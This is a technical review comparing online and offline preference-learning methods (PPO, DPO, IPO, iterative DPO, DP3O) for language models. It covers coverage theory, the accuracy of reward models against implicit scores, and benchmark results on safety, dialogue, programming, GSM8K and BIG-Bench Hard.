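In every run, the preferred answers in the original dataset became less likely than they were at the start, and their probability fell most in offline training. The offline policies learned to rank pairs correctly largely by making both answers less likely, the rejected one more so. The DPO and IPO losses permit this, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the fixed pairs, whether or not those answers are good.

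Tang and colleagues therefore tried a loss called Best-of-2, which trains the policy to imitate only the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, while offline training did as well or slightly better on the third, Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore seems to explain much of the gap for Best-of-2, though not for IPO. One plausible reason is that a policy can learn to imitate a good answer at any point in training, whereas making a bad answer less likely helps only if the policy was likely to write it.

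The last explanation was model size. The team trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy, and online training stayed ahead. The gap narrowed slowly as the policies grew, and it is unclear whether it would eventually close. On two of the three tasks, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled online data shrank faster, so coverage may matter more for large models. The evidence for these trends is weak because the team had limited computing power and had to use smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger policies.

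### Fixed data that works better

Tang and colleagues found a way to choose better offline data. They varied which models wrote the two answers in each pair, choosing from the starting model and online policies saved after 800 and 4,000 steps. The golden model labelled every pair.

| Writers of the two answers | Answers close to the starting model | Contrast between the answers | Offline result |
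|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, which the starting model had learned to imitate | Both | Small | Among the best |
| Starting model and 800-step policy | One | Large | Among the best |
| 800-step and 4,000-step policies | Neither | Large | Worse |
| 4,000-step policy for both | Neither | Small | Slight gain over the starting model |

A large difference in quality between the two answers didn't help if both were far from what the starting model would write. It helped most to have at least one answer that came from the starting model or was close to what it would write. Which of the two best options did better depended on the dataset.

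This is a reason for a team with a labelling budget to label answers sampled from its own starting model instead of using pairs that other models wrote. If the pairs already exist, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes weighting them so that the offline loss estimates the loss that on-policy training would use. Weighting can make better use of the answers in a dataset, but it can't add new ones.

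### PPO against DPO in safety and programming

Tang and colleagues used IPO for both online and offline training, so their result isolates the effect of sampling but doesn't show how PPO compares. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares PPO with DPO on dialogue, safety and competitive programming.

The safety experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The preferred answer in each pair was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. The policy was Llama 2 7B, first fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Evaluation models released with the dataset then rated the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the dataset creators' own model, so a negative score means less helpful than Beaver.

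| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
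| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Plain DPO was 44 percentage points behind PPO on safety, but most of that difference came from the data. The starting model was trained on Alpaca, so the answers in SafeRLHF were unlike its own. Fine-tuning it on the safe answers and then removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label cut the gap to under 4 points, and iterative DPO closed it.

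Helpfulness was harder to recover. Removing the pairs in which both answers were safe also removed the examples from which the model learned to be helpful, and its helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. Iterative DPO scored no higher, even though it used newly generated answers. PPO was the only method that combined near-perfect safety with a positive helpfulness score.

The gap was smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data, which has about 170,000 comparisons. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO won 42% of comparisons with DPO, lost 30% and tied the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. A reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO. By that measure, iterative DPO, which trains on fresh answers, closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, still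 cites PPO's lead over DPO on this dataset.

The gap between PPO and DPO looks much larger in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a model writes 1,000 programs per problem and submits ten of those that pass the public tests. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. It solved 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO, when much of its output was meaningless code.

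These figures are weaker evidence about learning from the same preferences, because PPO didn't use preferences here. It received a reward of 10 if a new program passed every test and 0 otherwise, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. The fall to zero also suggests that the DPO run broke down rather than just learning a little less. On APPS, another programming benchmark, iterative DPO used the model's own programs and the same tests, and still did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from. On the introductory problems, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% before this stage, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. Even there, the pairs weren't fully on-policy, because Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer when the model failed to write any correct program, which happened on many problems.

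PPO's lead also depended on getting its settings right. With a batch size of 64 and a basic implementation, PPO cut the introductory score on APPS from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages to a standard range brought it back to 38.1%, and a larger batch raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy added another two points. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues recommend batches of at least 512 sequences. A team that tries PPO briefly with default settings could easily conclude that DPO is better. At 7 billion parameters, even the tuned version scored slightly below the fine-tuned model (29.4% against 30.0%).

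### Online DPO with a stronger judge

Guo, Zhang and colleagues report the largest wins for online training in human ratings, in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 with DPO, IPO and SLiC. The offline runs used existing human preference pairs, while the online runs used the large version, PaLM 2-L, to judge answers from the model being trained. Three human raters compared the resulting models.

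| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Summarisation, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summarisation, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

Guo and colleagues asked raters to compare summaries from four methods. The raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, classic RLHF 6%, and RLHF with a reward model trained on AI labels 3%. Online DPO produced longer summaries, which raters often favour, but it still scored higher when the summaries compared were of similar length.

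The two arms didn't start from the same preferences, however. The online policy learned from a much larger model's preferences, and the offline policy learned from human labels. Guo and colleagues varied the size of the judge and found that the result depended heavily on it. With PaLM 2-L as judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of summarisation comparisons, as assessed by Google's Gemini Pro. The figure fell to 47% with the next size down, PaLM 2-S, and to 36% with a judge the same size as the policy. Human raters saw a smaller difference in that last case, giving the online model 3.41 out of 5 and the offline one 3.46.

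Training on fresh answers with poor labels can therefore do worse than training on old answers with good ones. But the result varies by task. On helpfulness, online DPO beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons even though the judge, PaLM 2-XS, was smaller than the policy, PaLM 2-S.

Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with the reward model from their AI-labelled RLHF run. This version beat the RLHF run but won fewer than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2-L judging responses directly. The form of the judge's feedback can matter too. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked an AI judge for scores instead of choices, and their method did better than online DPO with AI choices in tests using GPT-4-Turbo and the MT-Bench chat benchmark.

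### How far the results apply

Tang and colleagues' experiment is the cleanest of the three but the furthest from current practice. Its main policies had 770 million parameters, and the team fine-tuned them on answers of at most 128 tokens. The simulated judge came from the same model family as the policies. Real people are less consistent than a single network, so a reward model trained on their labels may be a poorer guide than the proxy was. A bad enough reward model can change the ranking of methods. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF with DPO, both sampling online, and finds that RLHF falls behind when its reward model is too simple to represent the true preferences.

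Comparing policies at equal KL also ignores the compute used to produce them. The online arm required training a proxy, then generating 256,000 answers over 4,000 steps and scoring them with it. The offline arm did none of this. The experiment shows that fresh answers led to more improvement for the same drift from the starting model, but a team short of GPUs also needs to know what else it could do with the same compute.

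Later work has confirmed the basic result, most carefully in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). The study used real human labels on the summarisation task and GPT-4o as an outside judge. Both arms used DPO with the same settings, and the policies and reward models started from the same fine-tuned model in Pythia, an open family of language models. The online arm sampled 25 answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst according to the reward model. It beat offline DPO with the same number of updates, even though Swamy and colleagues had tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results.

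Zhang, Zhou and Cai found the same ordering in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Their judge was again simulated, so this is closer to a repeat of the DeepMind design than to an independent check on it. In *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), which used the larger Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, methods that used the model's own answers clearly beat purely offline ones on three chat benchmarks.

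Training on fresh answers from the current model seems to explain more of the gap than PPO's particular loss does. *Humanline* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, PPO on static data performed about as well as offline DPO, and online DPO closed much, but not all, of the gap with standard PPO. Lanchantin and colleagues also note that DPO gave much stronger results when developers used the updated model to refresh its preference pairs. Developers of large models still test the options themselves. For an open model with a 70-billion-parameter version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tuned offline and online DPO separately and compared ways of combining them.

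Swamy and colleagues also built a new dataset in which the starting model wrote both answers in every pair and GPT-4o labelled them. With this dataset, one round of online DPO from the starting model did only about as well as offline DPO, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that fixed data work best when they are close to the starting model. But a round of online DPO on top of the finished offline model improved it further, with no new labels from GPT-4o.

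## Why does sampling help when it adds no new human judgements?

A reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO adds no human judgements, so the advantage of online training is puzzling. The data processing inequality states that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. Fitting a reward model and scoring new answers with it are both processing steps, so by this argument online training should at best match offline training.

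Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling is optional in theory, because a program with a reward model and enough computing power could work out the best policy without sampling a single answer. A language model also can't delete a token it has written, so the usual argument for letting a learner act, that it learns to recover from its own mistakes, doesn't fit it well.

The inequality concerns what an ideal learner could work out from the pairs. It doesn't determine how much a real network learns from a limited number of them, or how that network treats answers that aren't in any of them.

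### Answers that the pairs leave out

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their true scores are 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e^score gives 0.60, 0.82 and 2.01. Dividing each product by their sum, 3.42, gives the best policy: about 0.18 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.59 for C.

Now suppose labellers compare only A and B. With enough labels, B wins 73% of the comparisons, and the DPO loss is lowest when B is 1.36 times as likely as A. The loss has no term for C, so all four of these policies fit the labels equally well:

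| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average score minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.75 |

The reference model scores 0.60 on the last measure, so a DPO run that ended at the first row would fit the labels perfectly but make the model worse. In a real network, the probabilities of all the answers depend on shared weights, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C. The direction of that change depends on how the network generalises, because C appears in none of the labels.

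An online run finds C easily. The starting policy writes it one time in ten, so 25 samples have a 93% chance of including it. The reward model must then score C, even though no labeller compared it with another answer. If it gives C the correct score of 3, the policy can reach the optimum. If it gives C a score of 0, the best policy for that reward model writes C only 7% of the time and gets 0.61, barely more than the reference model. If C were a bad answer that the reward model wrongly scored at 3, the policy would write it 59% of the time. Sampling brings C into training, but the benefit depends on how well the reward model generalises.

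Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a theory of coverage, which measures how well the source of the pairs covers the answers a trained policy might write. They assume that the reference model wrote the pairs and look at the largest value of this ratio over all prompts and answers:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Global coverage means the ratio never exceeds some constant for any policy. In the example that constant is 10, because a policy could put all its probability on C. If the reference model gave some answer a probability of one in a billion, the constant would be at least a billion. Local coverage requires such a constant only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

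Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage. RLHF measures the KL penalty on answers sampled from the policy, so the penalty rises if the policy drifts towards answers that are unlikely under the reference model. DPO computes its log-ratios only on the fixed pairs. Suppose those pairs compare only answers A and B, and the reference model gives a third answer, C, a probability of one in a million. A policy could generate C 99% of the time, with a KL divergence of over 13, without changing the DPO loss on A and B.

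The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that true scores are bounded. The local coverage ratio is finite for any policy with a finite KL divergence, but it can grow exponentially with the divergence allowed, in which case the guarantee is of little use.

The theory also helps explain an odd result from the DeepMind experiment, in which the preferred answers in the dataset became less likely during every run. In the three-answer example, the best policy lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.24, although B won most of its comparisons, because C is the best of the three. Song and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of both answers in a pair is desirable when the network generalises to better answers outside the data. Otherwise, the lost probability can go to worse ones.

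To test the idea, they added a KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh answers that nobody scored. On the summarisation task, this hybrid had a higher win rate than DPO according to GPT-4, and a smaller KL divergence. Some of the benefit of sampling therefore doesn't require a reward model. But Swamy and colleagues note that adding such a penalty doesn't fully close the gap with online methods, and they observed a gap in their own experiments even though both arms used the same form of regularisation. Tang and colleagues' shuffled data also pose a difficulty for the idea, because those pairs covered the same answers as the online run and still gave little improvement with the IPO loss.

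### Coverage that improves during training

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes over several rounds of on-policy DPO. The first batch of labels moves the policy closer to the best policy. The next batch contains more of the answers that matter, so its labels are more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round.

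Their result compares the number of labelled pairs needed to bring the error in the policy's parameters down to ε. Let M measure how poor coverage can be at the start, and let R limit how far the best policy's parameters are from the starting ones. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the requirements are:

offline: at least M / ε²

on-policy: the larger of R² / ε² and M · log(R/ε)

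With M = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the offline method needs 100,000 pairs and the on-policy method needs about 4,000. Both need more pairs when initial coverage is poor, but for the offline method, poor coverage also increases the number of pairs needed for each further gain in precision.

The proof applies only to policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on a fixed set of features, and the best policy must be one of them. Each batch must also exceed a minimum size that grows with M. Most importantly for the puzzle, a labeller with the true preferences must judge every new batch. Each round then brings new information, so the result doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that with an inexact labeller, the policy would converge to that labeller's preferences instead. A frozen reward model is such a labeller. The theorem is a good argument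 for collecting human judgements during training, but it doesn't explain why sampling helps without them.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues first prove that sampling gives no advantage under certain conditions. If the reward model and the policy's implicit scores can represent exactly the same scoring functions, the policy network can represent the best policies, and both methods optimise perfectly, then RLHF and DPO have the same set of solutions, whatever answers the preference pairs cover.

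This result is compatible with the coverage theory because the two make different assumptions about scores. In the three-answer example, if the reward model could give C any score, RLHF would leave C's probability as undetermined as DPO does. If the reward model's scores must lie between 0 and 3, RLHF has to give C a probability between about 1% and 59%, while DPO without such a limit allows anything from 0% to almost 100%. RLHF's advantage in this example comes from the limit on the scores, and DPO would have the same advantage if its implicit scores had the same limit.

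Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on the summarisation task, using the Pythia models and matched settings described earlier. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
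| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| One online round from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| One online round after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass over the pairs improved the smaller model by 2.5 points, while an online round with the same number of updates improved it by 9.6. The larger model did slightly better when the online round started directly from the fine-tuned model.

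In each online round, the model wrote its answers before the updates began, so the answers became more out of date as training went on. Constant refreshing therefore can't explain these gains. Tang and colleagues found that when the answers were sampled mattered a great deal, but they used a different loss and paired random answers instead of the best and worst of many.

Extra samples might also make a solution easier to find without adding information, as extra filled squares do in a sudoku. To check this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for the online round. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

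Their preferred explanation is that a reward model has a simpler task than a policy. In their maze example, a judge only has to recognise a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a walker has to choose the right direction at every square. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished summary, while a policy has to choose each token based on how well the rest of the summary is likely to turn out. DPO's implicit score is a sum of token log-ratios, so learning it means learning the policy.

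Simple functions usually take fewer examples to learn, even in a network large enough to represent complicated ones. On this account, the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward model, and the second finds the best policy for it. Together, they search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would find the same solution as RLHF if it could be restricted to that smaller set, but they know of no practical way to restrict it directly. The preference pairs contain the same information for both methods, but identifying a good policy takes less of it when there are fewer candidates.

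Two measurements support the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. In the first, the policy wrote up to 25 summaries and a reward model picked the best. Reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave nearly the same results, whereas a larger policy improved them. In the second, Swamy and colleagues compared how much probability each type of model gave to the correct label on unseen pairs. At 1.4 billion parameters, the average was 0.593 for a separate reward model and 0.526 for DPO's implicit scores. Removing the reference model from DPO raised its average to 0.567, so regularisation accounts for only part of the difference.

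### Two tasks on which the gap closes

If the explanation is correct, online training should lose its advantage when writing a response is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways, each time adding a round of online training to a model already trained with offline DPO.

The first test used two-word summaries. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%. The online round then raised it only to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with almost 10 points for full-length summaries from a model of the same size.

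The other test used full-length summaries but replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference that the model can't see. A perfect judge would have to store the reference summary for every prompt, and a model that had stored those could copy them out. The offline model scored 0.354 before the online round and 0.352 after it. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

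These are the most direct tests of the explanation, but other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A learned reward model may also estimate overlap with unseen references poorly, in which case sampling against it shouldn't help much.

The ROUGE-L result counts against coverage as the only cause. In both this test and the earlier one with GPT-4o labels, the training pairs came from the model's own samples, and the main difference was how the answers were judged. An online round after offline DPO raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2% with GPT-4o's labels, but gave no gain with ROUGE-L labels.

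The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited human data, because the pairs would then determine the right choice at every token. Swamy and colleagues found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points as they varied the size of the dataset, wider than in their main comparison. They infer that the full summarisation dataset is still far too small to determine the policy. That is plausible, but it means the prediction remains untested.

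### A separate reward model is a more accurate judge

Several groups have found that a separate reward model judges new answers better than DPO's implicit scores do. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds that implicit scores depend more on superficial features of individual tokens and so generalise worse, especially to unfamiliar kinds of data. The two can share the same data, loss and underlying network, but a separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text instead of from token probabilities.

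*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai) measures how much this accuracy contributes to the gap. Its dialogue experiment used 4,700 training prompts and a reward model built on Mistral 7B as the simulated judge. The separate preference model and the policies started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The separate model matched the true preference probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit scores did, and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers.

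They also ran iterative DPO twice, changing only the judge that labelled the new answers. The win rates below average two comparisons, one against the starting model's answers and one against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method, with 2.8 billion parameters | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| Iterative DPO, labelled by implicit scores | 66.8% | not reported |
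| Iterative DPO, labelled by a separate model | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| DP3O, an offline method | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |

Training on fresh answers with implicit labels scored 3.5 points higher than offline DPO. Switching to the separate judge added another 5.9 points, over 60% of the total gain. This is the best available estimate of how much of the benefit comes from new answers and how much from better judging, though it comes from one small model family, one dataset and a simulated judge.

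DP3O, short for distilled preference probability policy optimisation, tries to get the benefit of better judging without sampling. It first trains the separate preference model on the fixed pairs. It then uses that model's estimate p, the probability that the labelled winner is really better, to soften the label for each pair:

target = α + (1 − α) · p

The policy learns to match this target with its implicit scores. If p is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85 and the best margin for that pair is 1.7. Ordinary DPO has no finite best margin.

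Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. The time saving is clear, but in this experiment DP3O closed only half of the gap to iterative DPO in average win rate. It came close when compared with the starting model's answers, winning 82.7% of the time while iterative DPO won 84.3%. Against the dataset's preferred answers, DP3O won 53.2% and iterative DPO won 61.1%. Using the softened labels in iterative training too raised the average win rate to 74.3%, so sampling still helped after the offline method had used the better judge.

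The gain seems to come from the separate model's estimate of which labels to trust. Softening alone doesn't explain it, because two earlier DPO variants that soften every label by the same amount scored 54.7% and 58.3%, both below ordinary DPO.

The implicit judge may be worse partly because it memorises labels more easily. Zhang, Zhou and Cai replaced the training labels with random ones and trained both types of model for three passes. DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, and its loss on correctly labelled validation pairs rose. The separate model's loss stayed at chance level on both. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the output layer that produces the separate score has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that produces token probabilities has 103 million. The rest of the network is the same size in both, so the separate model might also memorise random labels if it trained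 for longer, but the test does show that DPO fits them sooner under similar training.

A separate model helps only while its labels are good. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai flipped 30% of the training labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%, though DP3O beat both with 59.6%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO fell to 37.6%. Iterative DPO scored 19.3% after the first round, 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third, because the policy was training on its own answers with labels from a bad judge.

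### When a model is too simple for its task

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* examines whether RLHF and DPO remain equivalent when the reward model, the policy or both cannot represent what they have to learn. It first assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so any difference between the methods comes from what the models cannot represent.

| Reward model can represent the true scores | Policy can represent the best policy | Result |
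|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse and can be better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and can be better |
| No | No | Neither method is always better |

When the policy network is too simple but the reward model is not, RLHF learns the true scores and then finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit scores best match the preferences on pairs from the reference model. That policy may not write the best answers, and the study gives a case in which online DPO can't match RLHF either.

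When the reward model is too simple but the policy is not, DPO can still recover the best policy because it doesn't use a separate reward model. RLHF could therefore do worse than DPO if its reward model is very small, though in the summarisation experiments smaller reward models did as well as larger ones.

Sampling can also help when the reward model and the implicit scores are both too simple to be accurate everywhere. If they have the same limits, RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both. Training on pairs from the current policy pushes errors towards answers that the policy rarely writes, while a reward model made in advance is fitted without access to that policy. However, online DPO in this analysis uses the true preferences to label its new pairs. Like the convergence result of Kim and colleagues, the analysis therefore describes training with new judgements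 and can't explain the advantage of a frozen reward model.

A second part of the study drops the assumption of unlimited data. It considers two-token answers where the score for the first token depends on only k of d features, which a reward model can learn. A policy must also choose the first token based on how good the second is likely to be, which can depend on all d features. With n pairs, the reward model's error is at most on the order of √(k · log d / n), while the policy's error is at least on the order of d / n. Ignoring constants, for k = 10 and d = 10,000, a useful reward model takes about 90 pairs and a useful policy about 10,000.

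This supports Swamy and colleagues' explanation with a concrete case in which judging takes less data than writing, even though both models have the same number of parameters. The case is favourable, however, because the reward model needs a training method that looks for short lists of features, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do. The two bounds also cross at around a million pairs for these values of k and d, beyond which they no longer show an advantage for the reward model.

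Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agree with the main predictions. Freezing half of the policy's layers weakened it, and training only the reward model's last block and output layer weakened that model. RLHF did better with the weak policy, and online DPO did better with the weak reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit scores as the number of pairs fell.

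### How to separate the explanations

Some of these explanations are compatible. If judging is simpler than writing, a separate reward model should be more accurate, as Zhang, Zhou and Cai found. Razin and colleagues attribute the same accuracy gap to models relying on superficial tokens, which can happen whether or not good answers are hard to write. The explanations disagree more sharply about what would let offline training catch up. Coverage theory implies that it needs fixed pairs with a wider range of answers, while the accuracy explanation implies that better labels on the existing pairs would be enough. DP3O closed about half the gap with better labels.

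An experiment that varied the source of the answers and the source of the labels independently could settle much of this. It would use one task with long answers, one starting model and one loss. The answers would come from the original dataset, a single round of sampling at the start, or the current policy throughout training. For each of these, the labels would come from implicit scores, a separate reward model, or the simulated judge that defines the true preferences.

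If coverage is the main cause, sampled answers should beat the original ones even when the true judge labels both. If the judge's accuracy matters most, changing the labels should have a large effect and changing the answers a small one. If only answers from the current policy give an advantage, that would support Tang and colleagues' emphasis on timing. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's test of two judges covers some of these combinations of answers and labels, and suggests that both matter.

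To tell apart the two causes of the accuracy gap, researchers could reword the answers in a set of test pairs without changing their meaning. If Razin and colleagues are right, the implicit scores should lose much more accuracy than the separate reward model. If the difficulty of writing is the cause, rewording should matter less, and the accuracy gap should shrink on tasks such as two-word summaries.

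## How much does online training improve reasoning on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard?

When PPO and DPO are trained on the same preference pairs, PPO scores slightly higher on reasoning tests. For one dataset, the published figures can be separated by test, and the whole gain is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while none is on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mix of puzzles and language tasks. Gains on GSM8K are much larger when online training also has a stronger reward model, practice problems like those in the test, or a program that checks the final answer.

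### The two benchmarks

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 7,500 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each takes a few steps of arithmetic. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half that number in May, and the model must find the total, which is 48 + 24 = 72. A program checks only whether the final number is correct.

BBH is a 2022 set of 23 tasks chosen from the much larger BIG-Bench collection because the language models of the time did worse on them than the average human rater. They include sorting words, interpreting dates and tracking objects as people swap them. In one "web of lies" item, Fidel tells the truth, Jerry says that Fidel does, Vina says that Jerry does, Millicent says that Vina lies, and Raymond says that Millicent lies. The model must decide whether Raymond tells the truth. He does, because Vina tells the truth and so Millicent's claim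 is false.

Both tests are now too easy to separate the leading models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) lists GPT-4 at 92.0% on GSM8K. On BBH, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) measured 91.1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model in *Olmo 3*. They also removed saturated and noisy benchmarks from the suite they had used for OLMo 2, and the revised suite no longer includes GSM8K. The main comparison of PPO and DPO used an older model that scored below 50% on both tests, which left plenty of room for improvement.

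### PPO and DPO on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, the Allen Institute for AI's instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO. The DPO copy trained directly on the preference pairs. For the PPO copy, they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs and used it to score answers the copy generated to the same prompts. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each, while Chatbot Arena had only 20,465.

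They tested every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The reasoning score is the average of the GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) scores. The truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. It is the percentage of answers that two trained classifiers rate as both truthful and informative. Before preference training, the model scored 47.8 for reasoning and 56.6 for truthfulness.

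| Dataset | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | PPO's lead in reasoning | PPO's lead in truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 50.2 | 49.2 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 47.6 | 48.6 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | +5.4 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Average | 48.5 | 49.8 | +1.3 | −2.5 |

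PPO's average lead of 1.3 points in reasoning depends heavily on Nectar, a set of AI-ranked answers. Without Nectar, the lead is about 0.3 points. The Nectar gap is large partly because DPO lowered the model's reasoning score by 2.0 points. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on all 180,099 Nectar pairs instead of a third of them, the model scored 47.8, the same as before training. That would reduce the Nectar gap to 3.4 points, although PPO might also have improved with more data.

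Training DPO on smaller samples of the other large datasets also changed its reasoning score. The score was 1.0 point higher with the StackExchange sample than with the full 500,000 pairs, and 1.6 points higher with the sample of Anthropic's dialogues. These differences are similar in size to PPO's average lead over DPO, so one training run per dataset is weak evidence for that lead.

PPO also led by 0.7 points on the average of all six categories, a statistically significant difference in a paired t-test across the five datasets. The same test on the five reasoning gaps gives a p-value of about 0.3, so those gaps could easily be due to chance. The choice of dataset made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's reasoning scores ranged from 46.0 to 50.9.

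PPO's deficit in truthfulness is also concentrated in Nectar. Without that dataset, the average deficit shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.1, and PPO was ahead on UltraFeedback. On Nectar, DPO raised truthfulness by 11.5 points but lowered reasoning by 2.0 and coding by 6.1. PPO raised truthfulness by only 3.5 points but improved reasoning and slightly improved coding. This may be because DPO moved the model further from its starting point, which would bring both larger gains and larger losses. Comparing the models at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did, would test this.

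### Separate scores for GSM8K and BBH

Because the reasoning score is a simple average, anyone who knows the GSM8K score can work out the BBH score:

BBH = 2 × reasoning score − GSM8K

For the model before preference training, this gives 2 × 47.8 − 46.0 = 49.6. Ivison and colleagues report 49.5 directly, and the difference comes from rounding. Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B* lists a separate GSM8K score of 50.5 for a DPO model with the same overall average as the DPO model trained on UltraFeedback.

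| Training on UltraFeedback | GSM8K | Reasoning score | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 47.8 | 49.5 |
| DPO | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| PPO, 13-billion reward model | 53.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| PPO, 70-billion reward model | 58.0 | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| PPO, 70-billion reward model, extra maths and code prompts | 56.5 | 53.1 | 49.7 |

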